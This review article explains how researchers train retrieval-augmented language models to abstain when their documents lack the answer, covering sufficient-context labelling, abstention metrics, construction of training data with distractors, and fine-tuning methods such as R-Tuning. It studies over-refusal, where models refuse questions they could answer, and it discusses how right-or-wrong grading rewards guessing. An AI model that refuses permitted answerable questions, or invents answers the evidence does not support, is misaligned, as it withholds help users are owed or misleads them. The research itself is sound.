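# Training retrieval-augmented language models to abstain when the evidence is missing

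## What should a retrieval-augmented model do when its documents lack the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents, and a language model answers a question with those documents, called its context, in its input. Developers use RAG because a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights without any documents, goes out of date and does not cover a company's private files. But search often returns passages on the right subject that lack the fact the user asked for, and many models answer anyway. A model could instead abstain, meaning it says that it cannot answer from the material at hand. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to abstain when they should, but to judge these methods, one must first decide when a model should abstain.

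Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the problem with a trivia question about which famous laboratory contained the room 404 said to have given the "Page Not Found" error its number. They pair the question with two passages. According to one, the code is named after Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the central database of error messages stood. The other explains that a 404 error means a web server cannot find a page, and lists the usual causes, such as a mistyped address or a deleted page. Both passages are about 404 errors, so a search engine could easily rank either one first, but only the CERN passage answers the question. The web-server passage is a distractor, a text that resembles the question but does not help answer it.

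### Sufficient context

Relevance is therefore a poor test of whether a model should answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, under which a context is sufficient if it contains all the information necessary for a definitive answer. Formally, a question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" here means that A′ could be an answer to the question at all, so for a question about a birthplace, A′ has to be a location.

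This definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a rater needs only the question and the documents and can apply it in live use, where nobody has an answer key. For the same reason, sufficient documents can still be false. The CERN passage is sufficient even if the anecdote about Room 404 never happened, and a model that abstained perfectly by this test would still repeat false claims from its documents.

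Some contexts are harder to classify as sufficient or insufficient. If the context says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient to answer where Bob was born, because the reader would have to invent a link. If it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it becomes sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about his train journey to Marseille does. Contradictory or inconclusive documents also count as insufficient.

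Joren and colleagues tested whether a model could apply the definition of sufficient context. People labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, matched their labels 93% of the time when prompted with one worked example. A simpler check for whether the known answer appeared anywhere in the documents matched 81% of the time. Retrieval-augmented systems often lack the evidence they need, at least on hard questions. The Gemini rater found insufficient context for 55.4% of sampled questions in MuSiQue, a test set whose questions require several linked facts.

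On the roughly 50 hand-labelled pairs with insufficient context, five models from 2024 abstained on 50% to 73% and answered 15% to 40% incorrectly. Adding documents can make models abstain less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable because the documents answered some of the questions. But Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any context and 66.1% incorrectly when the context was insufficient. The questions with insufficient documents are probably harder than the rest, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

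### Two standards for answering

Sufficiency describes the documents. It leaves open whether a model may answer from memory when the documents fall short, and researchers disagree on this.

Under the context-only standard, the model should answer only if the documents contain the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) adopt this rule explicitly in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*. They allow a model to use its memory to interpret a passage, but not to answer from memory alone. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) take the same position in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, with fields such as healthcare in mind.

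Under the combined standard, the model should answer if either the documents or its parametric knowledge supply the answer, and abstain only if neither does. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, define the questions the model should answer as the union of those it can answer without documents and those whose retrieved passages contain the answer. To find the first set, they ask the model each question several times without documents and count the question as known if the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. Every question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it.

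The standards conflict when the documents lack an answer that the model learned in training. For example, if a model receives the web-server passage but learned the correct answer, "CERN", in training, it should answer under the combined standard and abstain under the context-only standard.

How often a model knows an answer that its documents lack depends heavily on the questions. Sun and colleagues counted these cases for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the retrieved passages lacked the answer to 4,630 questions, and the model knew 1,978 of those, or 43%. In Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the passages lacked the answer to 1,277 questions, and the model knew only 105, or about 8%. Whether a developer wants the model to answer or abstain in these cases therefore matters much more for the trivia questions than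 for the search queries, where it hardly affects the results.

The context-only standard lets a user check the answer against a passage and prevents stale memory from overriding a current document store. Its labels also stay the same for every model, whereas under the combined standard a question may be answerable for one model and unanswerable for another. The smaller LLaMA-2-7B, for example, could supply only 1,109 of the TriviaQA answers that its passages lacked. However, the context-only standard loses correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context.

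Memory explains only part of that figure. A blind guess at a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model needs both the documents and its memory, as when a passage lists the actresses in a film and the model has to recall which of them played a certain television role. Joren and colleagues state the combined ideal broadly enough to include such cases, since they say the model should answer if the context and its parametric knowledge together suffice. The union that Sun and colleagues use is narrower because it excludes questions that neither source answers alone, even if the two together would.

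### Counting the outcomes

Whichever standard applies, it divides the questions into answerable and unanswerable, and for each question the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. That makes six possible outcomes. Here is an invented set of 100 questions, with the context-only standard deciding what is answerable:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
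| Answerable | 45 | 6 | 9 | 60 |
| Unanswerable | 2 | 10 | 28 | 40 |

The two correct answers in the lower row are lucky guesses. Four measures summarise such a table:

- The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains: 28/40 = 70%.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains: 9/60 = 15%.
- Accuracy is the share of all questions with the right outcome, either a correct answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one: (45 + 28)/100 = 73%.
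- Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct answers to answerable questions: 45/(45 + 6 + 2 + 10) = 45/63, or about 71%.

This definition of precision follows Sun and colleagues and does not count the lucky guesses as correct. Counting them would make it 47/63, or 75%. Sun and colleagues call the correct abstention rate "abstain recall", while Li and colleagues report its complement, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered.

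No single measure is enough, as two crude policies show. One model abstains on every question. The other never abstains, and it answers 50 of the 60 answerable questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly.

| Policy | Correct abstention | Over-refusal | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 70% | 15% | 73% | 71% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 40% | undefined |
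| Never abstains | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A model that always abstains has a perfect correct abstention rate but is useless. Its accuracy looks poor here only because most of the questions are answerable; if 90 of 100 questions were unanswerable, its accuracy would be 90%. Li and colleagues produced such a model by training only on abstentions, without any examples that had answers. It answered none of the unsupported questions, but it also got none of the supported ones right.

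The choice of standard also changes the figures even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that in the example the model could have recalled the answers to 8 of the 28 questions it correctly declined. Those 8 count as answerable under the combined standard, so the correct abstention rate falls from 70% to 62.5% (20/32) and over-refusal rises from 15% to 25% (17/68).

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, report that when all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, models often refuse questions they could have answered correctly. They call this over-refusal because they judge whether a model should answer a question by whether it can answer without documents. Li and colleagues would count the same refusals as correct.

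### Why ordinary training favours guessing

A model that receives the web-server passage might still narrow the laboratory down to five candidates it considers equally likely. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and an abstention earns 0. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

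In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. They point out that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since the grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

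Developers also use the same scoring as a reward in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. Always answering maximizes the expected score under this reward. A particular training run may not find that policy, but the reward gives the model no incentive to abstain.

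Training by imitation has a different gap, which is that the training objective doesn't cover missing support if every example pairs a question and its supporting documents with the correct answer. Two models that behave identically on supported questions then get identical scores in training, even if one abstains without support and the other invents an answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on answers alone. It answered 66.1% of supported questions correctly and attempted every unsupported question. The model had also attempted all the unsupported questions before this training, so the training didn't create the habit, but it didn't correct it either.

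### Instructions without training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to refuse when the documents do not support an answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke tested this on four small open models before applying their own reward method. They used two biomedical question sets, BioASQ and PubMedQA, and two that require several steps of reasoning, BeerQA and StrategyQA. For each question, they replaced the documents containing the evidence with passages that only resembled it, so the correct response was always a fixed refusal code inside answer tags. The scores below are averages over three versions of the prompt.

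| Model | Correct refusals, average | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 52.0% | 30.8% (BioASQ) | 69.9% (StrategyQA) |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 57.8% | 47.2% (StrategyQA) | 80.0% (BeerQA) |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 62.7% | 48.4% (BioASQ) | 72.3% (PubMedQA) |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 74.9% | 66.2% (BeerQA) | 92.7% (StrategyQA) |

Qwen, the best of the four, failed on about a quarter of the questions, based on its published average of 74.9%. That figure may be an error, since Qwen's four separate scores average 79.8%, but the ranking is the same either way. A refusal without the proper tags counted as a failure, so some failures may reflect poor formatting rather than invented answers. Formatting less easily explains the variation between question sets. Gemma did worst on StrategyQA, where Qwen did best, and a developer could not have predicted from one set how a model would behave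 on another.

Li and colleagues saw an even wider spread with a single model. When instructed to abstain, Qwen3-8B still answered between 7% and 17% of the unsupported questions in three multi-step datasets, but 255 of 256 (99.6%) in TriviaQA. They attribute the difference to memorised answers, which are most readily available for trivia questions, so the instruction fails where the model can answer from memory. That fits the counts from Sun and colleagues, and it also means that some of these "failures" would be acceptable under the combined standard.

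### Alternatives to an instruction

A system can also search again when its documents are insufficient. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a user who asks for the specifications of the server in a certain project. The project documents mention only the server's ID, so the system has to look up that ID in a second database. Searching again reduces the number of questions with missing evidence, but some facts are in no database, and the system must still choose whether to answer or abstain when further searches don't find the evidence.

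Joren and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and added a filter for its answers. A simple statistical model scores each answer using the answering model's own estimate that it is right and a label for whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. The system withholds answers that score below a threshold. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. However, the labels came from a separate model with 24 billion parameters, which adds considerable overhead if the answering model has only 7 billion, so the researchers also tried fine-tuning.

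Training aims to teach the answering model itself to decide whether to abstain. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate responses that developers supply, some of which can be abstentions. In preference training, developers supply pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more frequent.

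## How are training examples with missing evidence made?

All of these training methods need examples in which the right response is to abstain, but ordinary question-answering datasets contain few of them. Their compilers usually start with answerable questions and attach passages that support the answers. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a positive-only bias, because a model trained on such data never has to judge whether its evidence is sufficient. Some contexts are insufficient by accident, as Joren and colleagues found for over half of their MuSiQue sample. But the target for those questions is still an answer, so a model trained to imitate it practises answering without enough evidence.

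SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, is unusual in including questions that its texts do not answer, and researchers still train on it, as in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026). However, it pairs each question with a single paragraph, whereas a retrieval system returns several passages of uneven quality. Retrieval researchers therefore often make their own examples with missing evidence. They take a question with known supporting passages, replace those passages with others, and change the target from the answer to an abstention.

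### The topic shortcut

The replacement passages largely determine what the model learns. Zhao and colleagues describe and reject the crudest version, in which half of the questions come with only their supporting passages and the other half with randomly chosen distractors. If the question about the 404 error comes with passages on volcanoes and tax law, the model can abstain correctly because nothing in the context mentions the web. It never has to notice that a passage about 404 errors doesn't name a laboratory, which it is likely to miss in use. In the answerable half, every passage is helpful, so the model never has to find the evidence among distractors.

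Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compared random passages with retrieved ones as replacements for missing evidence. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, removed the supporting passages and gave four open models ten other passages instead. Without any special training, the models abstained 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74% of the time when they came from BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. The rate was almost the same with one retriever that compares meanings. Training examples made with random passages therefore mostly practise what models can already do.

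Answerable examples need distractors too. In the same experiment, the models attempted 81.2% of the questions when given only the supporting passage, but as few as 70.2% when given nine distractors as well. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, add irrelevant passages to sufficient contexts because, they argue, a model rewarded for abstaining may otherwise learn to reject any context that looks messy.

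Besides topic, the number and order of passages and the wording of a question can also give away whether it is answerable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) controls for number and order in a test set by always supplying five passages and shuffling them. For *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark whose unanswerable questions concern facts that appear only in later documents, the researchers compared three models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

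### GRACE's construction

Zhao and colleagues build their training set in five steps:

1. Five retrievers each fetch five passages for every question. One always returns the supporting passages, one picks passages at random and one uses BM25. The other two search by meaning, and one of these adds a second model that re-sorts the results.
2. For each retriever separately, a random split assigns half of the questions to a sufficient set and half to an insufficient set. The split differs between retrievers, so the same question can fall on different sides.
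3. In the sufficient set, any supporting passage that the retriever missed replaces the lowest-ranked passage.
4. In the insufficient set, distractors replace any supporting passages, so the context still has five passages.
5. The researchers merge the five sets and delete duplicates, meaning the same question with the same context.

Retrieved contexts contain the evidence more often than they lack it. Without the even split between examples with and without evidence, a model could get most of the reward by always answering.

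One of their example questions, from the HotpotQA set, asks which two rivers' valleys contained the Roman road on which Upper Denton lies. The answer is the Tyne and the Irthing. Suppose one supporting passage places the village on a road called the Stanegate, another describes the Stanegate's route, and BM25 finds only the first. With an invented list of search results, the two branches look like this:

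| Rank | BM25 result | Sufficient branch | Insufficient branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper Denton (supporting) | Upper Denton (supporting) | A village in another county |
| 2 | A neighbouring parish | A neighbouring parish | A neighbouring parish |
| 3 | Roman roads in Wales | Roman roads in Wales | Roman roads in Wales |
| 4 | A Roman fort | A Roman fort | A Roman fort |
| 5 | Bridges over the Tyne | The Stanegate (supporting) | Bridges over the Tyne |
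| Target | | Tyne and Irthing | Abstention |

Both contexts are about villages, rivers and Roman roads, so the topic does not reveal the label. The model has to check whether the passages connect the village to a road and the road to two valleys. BM25 originally retrieved one of the two supporting passages, but one branch adds the missing passage and the other removes the one BM25 found. The construction therefore leaves out the difficult case where the model should abstain although only one link in the chain is missing.

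Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on the crude version of the data and tested it on 500 HotpotQA questions, 204 of which lacked evidence. Their percentages work out to abstentions on 122 of those 204 questions for the model trained on the crude data and 135 for the one trained on the full construction. The untrained model, with three worked examples in its prompt, abstained on 124, so training on the crude data seems not to have improved abstention. On answerable questions, the two trained models differed by one question. The result fits the shortcut explanation, but a gap of 13 questions from a single training run is weak evidence for it.

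Editing the contexts helped only when the test used a retriever that had not supplied training data. In that test, the full version had 418 correct outcomes, against 403 for a model trained on unedited search results. When the retriever had also supplied training data, the model trained on unedited results did slightly better, with 410 correct outcomes against 406.

### Substitution with BM25 alone

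Rajapakse and de Rijke use a simpler method for their training set, BeerQA. Each question appears three times: with its supporting documents alone, with those documents plus distractors, and with distractors only. In the third version, the target is the refusal code. They sample the distractors from the top results of a BM25 ranking, excluding the supporting documents. The cutoff is between 10 and 40 results, depending on the dataset. The second and third versions contain the same number of documents, which is fixed for each dataset at between 3 and 20.

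This design includes the same question both with an answer and with an abstention as the target, so the model cannot learn that certain questions are unanswerable. In GRACE, a question gets both labels only when the random splits for different retrievers disagree. However, this design takes all its distractors from one keyword-based ranking, while GRACE varies how closely they resemble the question. If every question appears once in each version, a third of the examples in this design call for an abstention, compared with half in GRACE.

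### When the supposedly missing answer is still there

Both recipes label a context as insufficient if the passages that annotators marked as supporting have been removed. This requires no further annotation, but annotators rarely read every document in a collection, so an unmarked passage may still contain the answer.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this assumption on RECOR, a set of multi-turn conversations about technical and scientific subjects. One question is why glucose meters detect glucose and not other sugars. A retrieved passage explains that the meter relies on an enzyme that reacts only with glucose, but the dataset marks the passage as irrelevant. By that label, a model that answers from the passage is wrong and should have abstained.

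Such errors became more common as search improved. Kochergin and Konovalov tested four retrievers of increasing quality and examined only contexts without a marked supporting document. Microsoft's phi-4, their main judge, classified 28% of these contexts as containing the answer with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. In a separate check with the first three retrievers, a small Qwen model correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions whose contexts phi-4 had labeled sufficient, but only 23% to 30% of those labeled insufficient. Phi-4's labels therefore reflect a real difference between the contexts, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

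The 72% probably overstates the problem for training sets like GRACE's. Most of the overlooked answers came from documents tied to the same conversation, such as the evidence for a neighbouring question, and a set of unrelated questions has fewer such documents. The figure also comes from unusual cases, in which a strong retriever failed to find the marked document. Still, on MTRAG, a conversational dataset with supporting passages chosen by human annotators, the share rose from 23% with the weakest retriever to about 40% with the two strongest. In training, each mislabelled example penalises the model for answering correctly and rewards it for overlooking evidence, which encourages over-refusal.

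The more closely a distractor resembles the question, the better it counters the topic shortcut, but the more likely it is to contain the answer. Franzone and colleagues address this by removing the supporting passage and every other passage from the same numbered part of their legal handbook. The remaining distractors were still hard enough that models answered about a quarter of the time instead of abstaining. This method needs a collection with clear sections. In other collections, developers can search each distractor for the known answer, which catches copies but misses paraphrases such as the one about the enzyme.

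### Labelling by reading the context

The alternative is to label each context by whether its contents are sufficient. Joren and colleagues compared four automatic methods for this on their 115 hand-labelled pairs, 62 with sufficient context and 53 without. The error counts can be calculated from the precision and recall they published.

| Method | Needs the known answer | Sufficient, labelled insufficient | Insufficient, labelled sufficient |
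|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | No | 4 of 62 | 4 of 53 |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge | No | 4 of 62 | 10 of 53 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 17 of 62 | 3 of 53 |
| Search for the answer's wording | Yes | 15 of 62 | 7 of 53 |

Mislabeling a sufficient context as insufficient teaches the model to refuse questions it could answer, while the reverse error teaches it to guess.

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, here whether the known answer follows from the context. Its positive labels are usually right, but it misses more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts. One cause is a faulty answer key, for instance when the context describes one person and the key refers to another with the same name. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) labels retrieved documents with entailment models specialised by subject. Checking one document at a time will work poorly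 on questions like the one about Upper Denton, since neither supporting passage entails the answer alone.

Searching a passage for the answer's wording takes so little compute that it can be done continually during training, which is why Park and colleagues use it. It fails when a passage contains the answer's words, such as "the Tyne and the Irthing", in some other connection, or expresses the right answer in different words. It is useless for yes/no questions, which make up much of the biomedical data that Rajapakse and de Rijke use for testing.

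A language model as judge made the fewest errors, but the 93% score comes from a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested on only 115 cases. A more recent comparison by Kochergin and Konovalov is less reassuring. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B labelled the same 4,290 contexts as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and agreed on 70% of them. Much of the disagreement involved the middle category. The researchers also gave the judges 858 contexts retrieved for other conversations, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of them and Phi-4 accepted 4.1%, but four smaller models accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%. Developers who use a small judge to save money could therefore train their model to guess. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend testing a judge on such mismatched contexts before trusting it, and using judges from more than one model family.

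A judge may also fill a gap in the context from its own memory and label the context sufficient. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) reduces this risk in its tests of sufficiency detection by removing every question that GPT-4o answers correctly without any context. This filter makes sense for testing a detector, but in training under the context-only standard it would remove useful examples, because instructions to abstain fail most often on questions with memorised answers.

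### Labels that depend on the model

The context-only standard always requires an abstention for the version of the Upper Denton example with insufficient evidence. Under the combined standard, the target is the answer if the model being trained can already give it without the evidence, so developers have to test the model before labeling examples.

Sun and colleagues question a model repeatedly without documents and count an answer as correct if it contains the wording of the known answer. They say this test agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. They separately use GPT-4o to judge whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer.

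Whether a question counts as known depends on the threshold developers set. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 of 10 attempts. With a threshold of 20%, the question counts as known, and the model is trained to answer it despite usually getting it wrong. With a threshold of 50%, the model learns to abstain on a question it can sometimes answer. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, because a model that knows nothing would still guess right about half the time.

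Reusing one model's labels for another also causes errors. In the TriviaQA test set, Sun and colleagues counted 3,588 questions that LLaMA-2-7B should decline, 2,976 for LLaMA-3-8B and 2,652 for LLaMA-2-13B. If a developer reused the 7B model's labels to train the 13B model, hundreds of examples would teach it to decline questions it can answer.

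## What does fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers achieve?

Once developers have labelled their examples, the simplest way to train on them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the label calls for an abstention, the target is usually a fixed sentence such as "I don't know". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the target, and P is the probability the model gives each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The more probable the target, the lower the loss. The formula treats an abstention like any other string of words.

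### One refusal sentence for many inputs

Answers differ from example to example, so training on "the Tyne and the Irthing" makes that answer more likely for one question and hardly affects the others. The abstention examples all use the same refusal sentence, and each one makes that sentence more likely.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training examples have "I don't know" as their target, and that the model has not learned to tell which contexts lack evidence. It then minimises its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 20% on every question. If it always gives its most likely response, it will refuse when its best guess has a probability below 20% and answer when its best guess is above 20%, whether or not the documents contain the answer. A real model also picks up some cues from the context, but the less it learns from them, the more its refusals depend on how common refusals were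 in training.

### R-Tuning

The method of relabelling questions and fine-tuning on them comes from work on models without retrieval. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the known one. They put the questions it answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. In one version, they replaced each answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", and fine-tuned the model on both sets.

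R-Tuning concerns parametric knowledge rather than knowledge drawn from documents. Some of its training questions came with supporting text, but the label depended only on whether the model had answered correctly, not on whether the text contained the answer.

The replacement version made the remaining answers more reliable. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-7B answered 44.1% of the questions after this training and got 86.0% of those right. A copy trained only on answers attempted every question and got 63.7% right. But the model trained to refuse answered only 37.9% of all questions correctly, so it lost many correct answers.

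Replacing answers with "I don't know" also discards the correct answers to the hardest questions. In their main version, Zhang and colleagues therefore keep every answer and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. The trained model first answers and is then prompted to state whether it is sure, so a developer can withhold the unsure answers.

The replacement version did worst with a model that knew little before training. On multiple-choice exam questions from subjects outside its training set, OpenLLaMA-3B answered only 2.4% and got 24.6% of those right, about what guessing among four options would give. The untrained model also scored at chance, so most of the refusals were reasonable, but the model had not learned which questions it could answer. The labels may be part of the reason, because one correct attempt counts as knowledge and a model that guesses will have about a quarter of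 such questions labelled "certain" by luck.

Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. Models trained with replacement refused 97.7% to 99.9% of them, while models trained only on answers refused 1% to 35%. A model that refused every question would also do well on this test, because it contains no answerable questions, but the models trained with replacement still answered 28% to 45% of the ParaRel questions.

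*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) offers an explanation for the over-refusal that such training causes. Labelling by correctness often gives two similar questions opposite targets, because the model answered one correctly and not the other. A model trained on such pairs may refuse both. In LLaMA-3-8B's internal representations, the exam questions marked "I don't know" overlapped heavily with those that kept their answers. Retrieval data carry a similar risk, since good distractors are designed to make sufficient and insufficient contexts look alike. However, these contexts still differ in whether they contain the needed evidence, which the model could learn to detect.

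### An early use with retrieval

In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for the 2024 KDD Cup, a retrieval competition. A perfect answer earned 1 point, an acceptable one half a point and "I don't know" nothing, while a wrong answer lost a point. They trained the model on the competition's questions after replacing most of the answers with "i don't know". Only comparison questions, questions with a false premise, and those answered by yes, no, true or false kept their original answers. The label therefore depended on the type of question, regardless of what the documents contained or what the model knew.

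The team won first place for false-premise questions in one of the competition's tasks. On 323 questions of all types, the model answered 15.2% correctly, 5.6% incorrectly and 79.3% with "i don't know", for a total score of 0.096. This is low, but always answering "I don't know" would have earned 0, and Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning had scored below 0 in 11 of 12 preliminary tests. Most of the improvement came from avoiding penalties for wrong answers.

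The model also answered "i don't know" to easy questions, such as which 2010 film Christopher Nolan directed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method made little use of the search results. They then tried sending film questions first to a Llama 3 8B that had not been fine-tuned, along with retrieved text, and that system answered the Nolan question with "inception". The change raised the total score only from 0.073 to 0.086, a gain of about four points summed over 300 questions.

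### Replacing a fifth of the answers

Joren and colleagues tested whether labels based on the documents work better. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each of two multi-step question sets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, they sampled 2,000 examples and made three training sets from them:

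- The first kept all the original answers.
- The second replaced the answers to 400 randomly chosen examples with "I don't know".
- The third also replaced 400 answers, but only in examples that their Gemini rater had labelled as having insufficient context.

They expected the second and third sets to make the model abstain more often and give fewer wrong answers. All the results below are for models that received retrieved documents.

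| Training | MuSiQue: correct | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

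Training on the refusal examples led to more abstention than training on the original answers, which had eliminated it, but not more than in the untrained model. With the third training set, the model abstained on 11 of 500 MuSiQue questions, compared with 59 for the untrained model. It also gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the untrained model on both question sets. Choosing the examples by their context instead of at random changed only five or six abstentions per 500 questions.

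The composition of the third set may explain part of this failure. About 56% of the contexts in the HotpotQA data, or roughly 1,120 of 2,000, were insufficient. Only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target, so about 720 still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. Similar contexts therefore had opposite targets, and most of those targets were answers.

The way Joren and colleagues chose the final model also worked against abstention. They found that training was unstable and that versions saved at different points gave very different results. They kept the version with the most correct answers, which favours models that attempt more questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relabelling a few hundred examples is not enough, but weaker evidence against SFT in general.

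### A separate model that decides when to answer

The filter that Joren and colleagues used instead of fine-tuning is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the answering model's confidence and a separate rater's sufficiency label into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency).

Sufficiency is either 1 or 0. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c are fitted to examples with known outcomes. For open models, the researchers estimate confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether the answer is right. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

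Unlike fine-tuning, a threshold on the score lets each organization adjust how often the model refuses without retraining it. A hospital can set a high threshold and accept many refusals, while a creative-writing service can set a low one.

The gains of 2% to 10% in accuracy among answered questions were uneven. Using the combined score instead of confidence alone improved Gemma 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by over 10% when the model answered only the highest-scoring questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, Gemma answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly overall, and the weight c was 0, so the sufficiency label had no effect on the combined score.

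### Putting irrelevant documents into training

R-Tuning's training examples contain no retrieved documents, so a model trained on them may handle irrelevant documents badly. Zhou and colleagues compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. Like Sun and colleagues, they first asked the model each question repeatedly without documents, and sorted the questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown". The model should answer questions in the first two groups and refuse the others. Whether any of the documents in the context helps is a separate condition.

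R-Tuning trained the model on questions alone, with "I don't know" as the target when the model didn't know the answer. One version of in-context fine-tuning used the same targets but added irrelevant documents to every prompt. This teaches the model to ignore the documents and answer from memory if it can. Another version added only helpful documents and always used the correct answer as the target.

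The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B. Questions are "known" or "unknown" according to the model's parametric knowledge, and accuracy counts both correct answers and refusals of unknown questions. The shares of unknown questions refused are calculated from the other published rates, which are consistent with a test of 300 questions, 152 of them known.

| Training | Known, refused (10 irrelevant documents) | Unknown, refused (same) | Accuracy (same) | All questions, refused (1 helpful, 9 irrelevant) | Accuracy (same) |
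|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 76% | 45.7% | 7.0% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 58% | 62.0% | 23.0% | 78.7% |
| In-context, helpful documents | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

With only irrelevant documents, the untrained model refused known and unknown questions at almost the same rate, so its refusals had little to do with what it knew. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates, which is close to what one would expect if it had simply made the refusal sentence more likely for every question. In-context fine-tuning with irrelevant documents did better, since the model refused fewer known questions and more unknown ones.

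Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models handle irrelevant text. They measured how well each model kept using its own knowledge when all ten documents were irrelevant. The untrained model scored 19.1% and the R-Tuning model 13.8%, while the model trained with irrelevant documents scored 63.2%. They conclude that R-Tuning mainly teaches a model to refuse according to its internal state, without making it resist misleading documents. With no documents at all, the R-Tuning model also scored lower than the untrained one (44.4% against 57.9%), so the training seems to have damaged its ability to recall facts.

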